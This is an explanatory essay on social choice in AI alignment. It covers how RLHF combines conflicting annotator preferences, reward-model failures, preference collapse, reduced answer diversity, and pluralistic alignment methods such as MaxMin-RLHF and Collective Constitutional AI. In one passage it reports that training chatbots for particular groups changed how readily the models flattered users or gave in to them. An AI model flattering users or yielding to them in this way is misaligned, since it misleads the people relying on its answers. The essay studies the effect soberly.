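Developers often ask several annotators about the same pair, record the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. In the example, the records would then show A beating B, A beating C and B beating C, with no trace of the 49%. A wins the most contests, so it now gets the highest reward in place of the answer that explains both sides, even though 49% of annotators like A least. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is called Copeland's rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have prepared their data by keeping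 only the majority's choices.

The method used to combine conflicting ratings can affect a model's output. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) trained models on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and found that keeping the disagreement in the data reduced toxic output 53% more than majority voting did. Because this result measures only toxicity, it doesn't show that people with minority values would prefer the resulting model.

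### Counting one answer several times

Language models often produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and the Borda count is sensitive to such near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to both B and C, the other 40% prefer both to A, and 70% of all annotators prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons, so its Borda score is 0.6, while B's is 0.55. If two paraphrases of C are added, A's score stays at 0.6, but three of B's four comparisons are now against versions of C. B wins 70% of those, so its score rises to 0.625 and it overtakes A, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

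In 2025, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed fixing this by weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. The three versions of C then share roughly the weight that C had alone, and A wins again. Their proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as the wording changes. The method also requires a definition of "close". A measure based on vocabulary might treat "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong" as near-duplicates, even though they express opposite values.

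### How a unanimous preference can lose

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher. But a real reward model cannot set each answer's score separately. It calculates scores from the answers' features, so that it can also score answers no annotator has seen. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple model of this kind, which adds up weighted features, can reverse a unanimous preference.

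Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with a simple case. In the version here, with numbers and labels added for illustration, annotators value tact twice as much as usefulness, and the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Usefulness | Tact | Value to annotators (½ × usefulness + tact) | Fitted reward |
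|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

All the annotators prefer Z to Y, but the reward model ranks Y higher. X differs greatly from the other two answers, mainly in usefulness, so the model can improve its predictions most by putting nearly all its weight on usefulness. To rank Z above Y, it would have to weigh tact more heavily than usefulness, which would shrink X's lead and make the model less confident in two of its three predictions, that X beats Y and that X beats Z.

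Disagreement among annotators limits the size of the weights, even if developers set no limit. A large gap between the scores of two disputed answers implies that the dissenters' choices were extremely improbable. Training penalizes assigning such low probabilities to choices that annotators actually made, so it holds the weights down.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist in more complex reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. They also show that suitable comparison data can remove it for simple weighted models. If the differences between compared answers point evenly in every direction and are all the same size, the model's rankings match unanimous preferences, though they may still contradict a majority's.

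Hollender and Kraiczy think this failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because one answer can easily be better on all of them, whereas thousands of annotators rarely agree completely. The failure also shows that a reward model can lack even the minimal guarantees of the voting rule it approximates. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, tested a fitting method that penalizes violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On a data set with individual annotators' choices, it produced 16% fewer violations than the usual fit. These were simple weighted models, so the result is weak evidence of how often the reward models behind commercial chatbots make such errors.

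### What comparisons can't reveal

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons would leave Dahl's problem of intensity unsolved, because comparisons don't show how much people care. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that comparisons leave out people's reasons and don't let raters separate what they personally like from what they think would be good for the public.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare this can cost. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and define a method's distortion as the worst possible value of

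(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility under the trained model)

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half the utility it could have.

They also assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. A number *η* sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When *η* is low, people waver unless they care a lot, so how consistently they choose reveals something about how much they care. Their choices reveal less about this when *η* is high, because they then consistently pick the answer they value more even if they barely care.

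Suppose *η* = 5. One answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a utility of 0.1 for the 80% and 0 for the 20%. The minority chooses its favourite 99% of the time, while the majority, whose preference is weak, chooses against it only 62% of the time. Overall, the minority's favourite wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer. The results therefore don't distinguish it from the others, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

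Gölz and colleagues use such cases to prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (*η*/2) · (*e*^*η* + 1) / (*e*^*η* − 1)

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is provably at most *D*². For large *η*, its distortion is at least about *η*, which is twice the best possible.

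| *η* | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the chatbot must stay close to its starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *η*. Suppose most comparisons involve an excellent answer that the starting model almost never gives. Training can't make that answer common, so it effectively chooses between an answer that is slightly useful to nearly everyone and one that is useful only to a tiny minority. Both usually lose to the excellent answer, but the minority's strong support can make its preferred answer lose slightly less often. The reward model then scores that answer higher, and the chatbot learns to give it even though it is worthless to almost everyone.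 For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the distortion has no upper limit.

Developers could reduce the loss by asking annotators for a little more information. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under certain conditions, to work out what types of people are in the population and in what proportions. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also provide the missing information, and the time they take to decide may indicate how strongly they feel.

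### Nash learning from human feedback

An alternative method dispenses with scores. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture can beat. Let *M*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. The method seeks probabilities *p* such that, for any rival probabilities *q*,

average of *M*(*y*, *z*) ≥ 0, when *y* is drawn from *p* and *z* from *q*

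Voting theorists call *p* a maximal lottery. Developers find it by training the chatbot to win comparisons against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion than a maximal lottery does. This holds regardless of which pairs annotators compare and how close the chatbot must stay to its starting model.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. If majorities form a cycle, it spreads the probability among the options. For the neighbours' second profile, it would give the car park a 60% chance and the garden and playground 20% each. The car park gets the most weight because it beats the garden, whose victory over the playground is the largest of the three.

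In the example about meat, however, Nash learning always gives answer A, which 49% of annotators rank last. Suppose A is worth 1 and B 0.9 to the other 51%, while A is worth 0 and B 1 to the 49%. With *η* = 5, the 51% would pick B often enough for it to win 68% of comparisons, and Nash learning would not choose A. But if they always picked A, it would win 51% of comparisons and Nash learning would choose it, giving an average utility of 0.51 when B would give about 0.95. The guarantee therefore depends on people revealing weak preferences by being inconsistent, and it covers only the worst case. The Borda count does better here because it happens to choose B.

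A test with real ratings suggests that losses can be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used separate ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A version that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. But tastes in coffee may be a poor guide to disputes about religion or abortion.

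*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, published in June 2026, reports that developers had not yet applied such social choice methods to widely available models.

### When a majority becomes nearly everyone

The second stage of training can magnify small differences in score. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse the simplest case, in which annotators choose between two answers and a share *p* prefers the first. The gap between the fitted scores is then the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When this goes into the formula for the ideal chatbot, the two answers appear in the ratio

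*π*₀(*y*) · *p*^(1/*β*) to *π*₀(*z*) · (1 − *p*)^(1/*β*)

Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Annotators who prefer the first answer | How often the chatbot gives it, *β* = 0.1 | How often the chatbot gives it, *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% |
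| 60% | 98% | almost always |
| 80% | 99.9999% | almost always |

If one person in five prefers an answer, the trained chatbot ends up giving it one time in a million. Researchers call this preference collapse. When there are more than two answers, training favours the one with the highest reward, which may not be the majority's choice. In the example about meat, a chatbot with *β* = 0.1 that started by giving A, B and C equally often would end up giving B about 99.9% of the time.

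Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which keeps the chatbot's answers both plausible by the standards of the starting model and varied. They propose controlling these two effects with separate settings. With the setting for variety at its proportional value, an 80–20 split among annotators would produce an 80–20 split in the answers, apart from the starting model's influence. In their experiments, however, the chatbot performed best between that value and standard training, because too much variety lowered the quality of its answers.

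Some disagreement is also error. In a widely used set of ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to noise. Condorcet's jury theorem can justify amplifying the majority view when people disagree because of factual mistakes, but not when they disagree because of different values. The records don't show which of these caused a given disagreement.

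### Do real models give a narrower range of answers?

These theorems describe the ideal endpoint of training, which real models may never reach, so researchers have to measure what actually happens. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. Some answers reflected traditional or secular values, and others emphasized security or self-expression. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models.

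People's preferences varied widely within every country and centred on balanced answers. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. This doesn't fit the idea that training simply finds a middle position. The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused the lean, because it didn't compare the models with earlier versions. The lean could come from unrepresentative annotators, who supply many sets of ratings, or from the text that models first learn from.

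The narrow range of answers makes later training harder, because annotators can't choose an answer they aren't shown. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked the model for four answers representing diverse values, 60% did. With these more diverse sets, even standard training methods learned such preferences much better.

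*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares models before and after each training stage. It uses Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish the intermediate versions, and measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The table gives average diversity over 15 kinds of task, as a percentage of the starting model's diversity.

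| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think", which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| "Instruct", which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost about two-thirds of their diversity, mostly before they learned from any preferences. Think's example answers came from only two other models, which probably explains its steep early drop. Some of the preferences came from a GPT model instead of people. The way training combines human votes can therefore explain only part of the loss.

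The loss was especially severe on questions about values. On PRISM, a set of conversations designed to bring out differences in values, the diversity of Think's answers fell by 78%. The answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or confusion. Instruct's answers became more alike in both meaning and the positions they took.

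Less varied answers can also be better. In creative writing, both versions lost 63% of their diversity, yet a judging model chose their stories over the starting model's more than 97% of the time. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) shows that results vary with the kind of diversity researchers measure. One study it reviews found that models trained on preferences wrote code with less varied wording but produced a wider range of working programs.

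*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remained. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who might also compare time to a river.

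Schaeffer and colleagues increased variety just by changing the prompt, as did the researchers who ran the survey in five countries. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but the change they tried was switching off a model's reasoning. Together, these results suggest that trained models can still produce many of the less common answers but seldom offer them unless asked.

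Average scores can hide worse results for smaller groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on two sets of ratings and checked how clearly it favoured the answers chosen by people with different levels of education. The model tended to do worse for groups with few annotators, because each comparison counted equally and larger groups supplied more of them.

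### Can training end in deadlock?

Training on human ratings always produces a model, unlike a parliament, which can fail to pass a law. The fitting procedure produces a set of scores however much the annotators disagree. No annotator has a veto, and the developer doesn't need any particular share of them to approve the result.

Training comes closest to gridlock when the annotators split evenly. Two answers that each win half their comparisons against every rival get equal scores, so training leaves their relative frequency as it was in the starting model. That model becomes the status quo, although nobody voted for it and it may be far from neutral. A small majority can easily overturn this status quo, unlike one protected by vetoes. With *β* = 0.01, a shift from 50% to 51% of annotators raises an answer's frequency from 50% to 98%.

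Otherwise, disagreement affects what the chatbot says. If the comparisons include an answer that most people find acceptable, the Borda count tends to rank it highly. That can be a real compromise, but critics object that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If the annotators see only opposing answers, or the developer keeps only majority verdicts, one side can win almost every time. In either case, someone who asks the chatbot about meat gets a confident reply and can't tell whether 51% or 99% of annotators preferred it. Ben can stop a car park he thinks is morally wrong, but as an annotator he could only choose the other answer, and his choice would count the same as that of someone who hardly cared.

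## What do pluralist approaches to AI alignment offer instead?

A chatbot trained in the usual way may give almost everyone the same answer about eating meat, even if its annotators were nearly evenly split. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or serve several human value systems instead of one averaged target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

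### One question, three designs

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) compare the designs by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

| Design | What the chatbot does | What a test must show |
|---|---|---|
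| Overton | Presents all three positions in one answer | The answer includes the views people hold and no others |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen viewpoint, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first | The answer follows faithfully from that viewpoint |
| Distributional | Gives one position per conversation, in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20% | The proportions match those in the population |

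The first design takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The design suits requests for advice, because the user sees several views before forming one. But somebody has to decide how wide the window should be. If it is too wide, a fringe opinion gets the same space as a common one, and if it is too narrow, the user never learns that some people disagree.

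A steerable chatbot suits someone who wants advice consistent with their religion, or a novelist writing a character with unfamiliar politics. Its developer must still decide which viewpoints to allow. The chatbot may also produce a stereotype when a user asks for a particular group's view.

The distributional design helps researchers simulate a survey. It serves an individual less well, because a resident who asks once about car-free streets gets one view and no sign that others exist. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer filters them out. And someone has to choose whether to match the opinions of the city, the country or the world.

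A model can score well overall and still make serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the group, but it leaves out a view that one person in ten holds. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

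Researchers have studied the Overton design least. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both a design and the real population it should represent, and only four examined Overton pluralism. One earlier system produced answers with several perspectives by merging replies from models that were each trained on a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives itself.

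All three designs change what a chatbot tells people about car-free streets, but the city must still decide whether to have more of them.

### A separate reward model for each group

To serve several groups, a developer first has to learn what each one prefers. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model can do this badly. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two conflicting sets of preferences, varied the size of the majority, and measured how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

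| Majority annotators for each minority annotator | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so with a large majority the model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance.

One pluralist approach trains a separate reward model for each group, without needing to know in advance who belongs to which. The procedure starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps. In a test with two kinds of simulated annotator, it had sorted them all correctly after four rounds.

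The developer must still combine the groups' scores if everyone is to use the same chatbot. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the maximin rule. If *F*ᵤ(*π*) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives to chatbot *π*, training looks for the chatbot that maximizes

min over all groups *u* of *F*ᵤ(*π*)

Each training step adjusts the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest. In one test, a chatbot trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority beat the original chatbot in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards, but only 45% by the minority's. The max-min version won 57.5% by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, and the test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

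In another test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. Both groups could be satisfied because their wishes were compatible. When wishes conflict, max-min training gives the worst-served group something close to a veto, since no gain to the others can make up for a loss to that group. It also requires scores from different reward models to be comparable. Otherwise, a group whose model happens to give low scores would get priority even if its members were content.

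*MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training can be unstable, because it balances competing goals, and expensive, because it needs several reward models. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a milder version that gives every group some influence but gives more to those that training has served badly. If *h* is a running average of a group's past scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, the group's weight is proportional to

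*e*^((1 − *h*)/0.1)

If two groups have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, the worse-served group gets 73% of the weight and the other gets 27%. In tests on national and demographic survey data, this weighting raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with simple averaging. In most of the tests, it also had a higher average score than a method that counted only the worst-served group. However, the models were small, and the tests used another model's predictions of each group's opinions in place of the groups themselves.

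A developer can also train a separate chatbot for each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They tested the models on questions whose most common answer differed between the groups being compared. Direct preference optimization raised how often a model chose its own group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6% of questions. Telling the model which group to represent raised it only to 30.2%.

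Equal amounts of training did not help all groups equally. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. The match with women improved about three times as much as the match with men, and ended up better. Training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to them, even in conversations with no clue about the user's group. Some forms of this behaviour increased and others decreased, and the pattern differed by group.

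Even a perfect match would have represented only each group's most common answer. Desmet and colleagues found that gender and party account for little of a country's disagreement about values, so many people would disagree with the chatbot meant to represent them. Brodkey and colleagues reach a related conclusion mathematically, showing that their welfare guarantee for a group becomes much stronger if a single mix of answers suits nearly all its members.

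### Keeping the disagreement without sorting people

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid sorting people into groups at all. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and require that for every pair of answers

weighted share of reward models that prefer *y* to *z* = share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*

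In the earlier example about eating meat, two reward models can reproduce the annotators' choices, which no single set of scores could do. One, weighted 51%, ranks the answers A, B, C, and the other, weighted 49%, ranks them B, C, A.

Real annotators have far more than two rankings, but a small number of reward models can match them approximately. Suppose a developer picks *k* annotators at random and builds a separate reward model to copy each one. For a pair of answers that splits annotators *p* to 1 − *p*, the expected squared error in the models' split is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Some set of 25 reward models therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points.

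Developers can't usually copy individual annotators, because they see only a few choices from each. Halpern and colleagues instead add reward models one at a time and train each to correct the earlier ones' errors. On four data sets, two to four reward models matched the split among annotators better than the best possible single model. The single model is fairly easy to beat, because they assumed it takes one side of every comparison, so it misses a 63–37 split by 37 points. One of the data sets used scores from models instead of human annotators.

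The percentages do not show which viewpoints people hold, either. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison between two answers then splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them A, C, B and half ranked them B, C, A. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. A set of reward models could therefore match the percentages perfectly while representing the wrong population.

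After training a chatbot with each reward model, the developer can build any of Sorensen's three designs. The system can show the user every chatbot's answer, let the user choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without making the match much worse. Removing them could keep out dangerous answers, but it could also exclude the views of a small group that disagrees with everyone else for good reasons.

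### Statements that represent a population

Generative social choice represents a group's differing opinions with a short list of statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) first ask people to describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then drafts statements and predicts how strongly each person would agree with them. To represent 100 people with five statements, the procedure looks for a statement that suits 20 of them well, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the search with the rest. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, looks for one statement that the whole group can endorse.

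If the model's drafts and predictions are perfect, this procedure guarantees a form of proportional representation. Suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement at least four out of five. Then at least one of them must already have a statement that he or she rates that highly. The guarantee is modest, because the other 19 may still be dissatisfied, but it covers every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of.

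In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues summarized the opinions of 100 Americans in five statements. They then assigned each statement to 20 people in a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Few methods satisfy so many people on abortion, but the five statements, unlike the clauses of a law, did not have to be consistent with one another.

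In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow statements of different lengths within a limit on the total number of words. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would misrepresent the group, so their method gives the common opinion nine-tenths of the words. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Average satisfaction was between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 for the best alternative in each case. A language model estimated these scores from what people had written, so the participants themselves might have given different ones.

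### Public input into written principles

Some developers also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to criticize and compare answers, which reduces the need for human ratings. Somebody still has to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey, so this method moves the problem of combining preferences to an earlier stage.

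In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a list of principles for how an AI system should behave. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. To favour statements that both groups supported, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, while a statement with 60% support in both scores 0.36. If the groups were the same size, a simple count of votes would rank the two statements equally. Multiplying the shares favours compromise, much as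 Nash's bargaining solution does.

About half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and were about equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias in nine social categories.

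The score tends to exclude statements on which the two groups disagree. For example, participants were divided over whether an AI system should put the common good above individual liberty, and the final list did not settle the question. When a user raises it, the model still has to respond, and its answer depends on its other training.

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contested requests and compared their judgments with the document. Most agreed with it. OpenAI revised the text in response to some of the disagreements and decided not to act on others, so participants could advise the company but not overrule it.

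On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness to intent comes first, within limits that OpenAI sets, which makes the approach closest to the steerable design. OpenAI also removed many detailed rules about style because it wants more capable models to use judgment in cases their instructions don't cover.

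People may find it easier to agree on five broad values than on hundreds of detailed rules. Such an agreement is the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two people who both endorse "care" can still disagree about the caring answer to someone considering an abortion, so the model has to settle that case itself.

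### Are preferences the right target?

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue in *A matter of principle?* that neither following users' intentions nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" is an adequate goal for AI. These goals leave too many cases open and don't explain why the people an AI system affects should accept its behaviour. For example, if a landlord asks a chatbot to help evict a tenant, the tenant has a claim to fair treatment despite not being the user. Gabriel and Keeling think AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process, so that people with different values have reason to accept them.

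Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aligning AI with preferences at all. They want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake. If the five neighbours used a chatbot as a mediator, it might have a duty to keep Dev's confidences even if the other four would prefer to hear them. The duty would come from what people can reasonably expect of a mediator, and a survey of the neighbours' current wishes would not reveal it.

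Negotiation may also produce an unjust agreement, or none. Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise the problem of injustice in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and surveys in which majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. A model that matched the views of such populations would repeat them, and a negotiation among people who hold these views might endorse them.

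Kazeev and Phan want developers to set a fixed minimum standard before accommodating differences in values. A model should try to give competent help, but never at the expense of factual accuracy, honesty or respect for the rule of law. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond that minimum, Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation, or individual freedom against duty to family.

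One objection is that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competent advice by its results, a model's honesty by whether its statements match its own estimates, and the rule of law by whether officials apply rules predictably.

This reply is convincing about accuracy, but the floor seems too weak to exclude all the views that worry them. Evidence of harm to children can show that physical punishment is bad advice for parents who want healthy children. But the belief that same-sex relationships are wrong need not involve a factual error, a lie or a broken law, so it is harder to see which part of the floor excludes it. To exclude it, a developer would need a further principle, such as equal respect for persons, and people disagree about what that requires. Sorensen and colleagues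 also accept that developers may exclude some answers, so the two sides differ mainly over how much to exclude and whether to do it first.

In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues assume that deep disagreements will last and ask how people can live together anyway. They argue that conventions, norms and institutions hold diverse societies together, and that people need not converge on the same values. On this view, different communities could set different norms for the AI systems they use, and developers would not need one set of norms for everyone.

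Leibo's approach works best for matters that affect only one community. Someone who regards another community's practice as an atrocity will not accept it as a local custom. The approach therefore needs limits on what a community may do, and setting those limits requires a decision that covers everybody.

### Who chooses the rule?

Averaging, max-min and proportional representation can give different answers, so somebody has to choose among them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what chatbots do when two people ask for a joint recommendation. In one case, Ana and Dev (names added here) rate five options from 0 to 10.

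| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but D is best for whoever is less satisfied. Du gave three models 1,200 cases in which these two rules disagreed. Half used random ratings and half used real people's film ratings. Depending on the version of the request, the users didn't mention how to combine their ratings, told the model not to choose a method for them, or asked it to choose a reasonable one.

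| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option when users did not mention the method | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option when users kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option when users handed over the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the highest total after users handed over the choice, random ratings | 79% | 53% | 81% |
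| Chose the highest total after users handed over the choice, film ratings | 58% | 41% | 86% |

The second row mainly shows that the models followed instructions, since the users had told them to ask first. When they asked, they helpfully explained which method led to which option. The first row is more revealing because it shows that the models nearly always chose the method themselves unless someone raised the question. Two people who received a recommendation might never realize that another reasonable method would have favoured the other person.

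Letting the models choose the method did not produce a consistent one either. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so the differences between them did not come from arithmetic mistakes. In a separate test that did not specify a method, repeating the same request changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. These were simple choices between two people with numerical ratings, and models may behave differently in a long conversation with a larger group.

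If Ana and Dev choose the rule themselves, their original conflict can return. One rule selects an option they both rate 4, while the other selects an option Ana rates 1 and Dev rates 9. Once they know this, voting for a rule amounts to voting for an option. If both must agree on the rule, each can block the one that favours the other, and they may end up with no recommendation.

They could avoid this by agreeing on a rule before they see any ratings, when neither knows whom it will favour. Buchanan and Tullock imagined people choosing a voting threshold from a similar position. But that uncertainty is harder to maintain when people already know their values are unusual. A small religious community can predict that averaging will usually go against it and that max-min will protect it, and a large majority can also predict how each rule will affect it.

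If groups with widely different values all had to consent to the rule for training a shared AI system, the deadlock that ordinary training avoids could return. A majority vote on the rule would prevent deadlock, but would let the larger groups choose the method that suits them. In practice, developers choose the rule. If they promised to wait for agreement on a better rule but kept their current models in service, the existing method would become the status quo, and whoever benefited from it would have little reason to agree to another.
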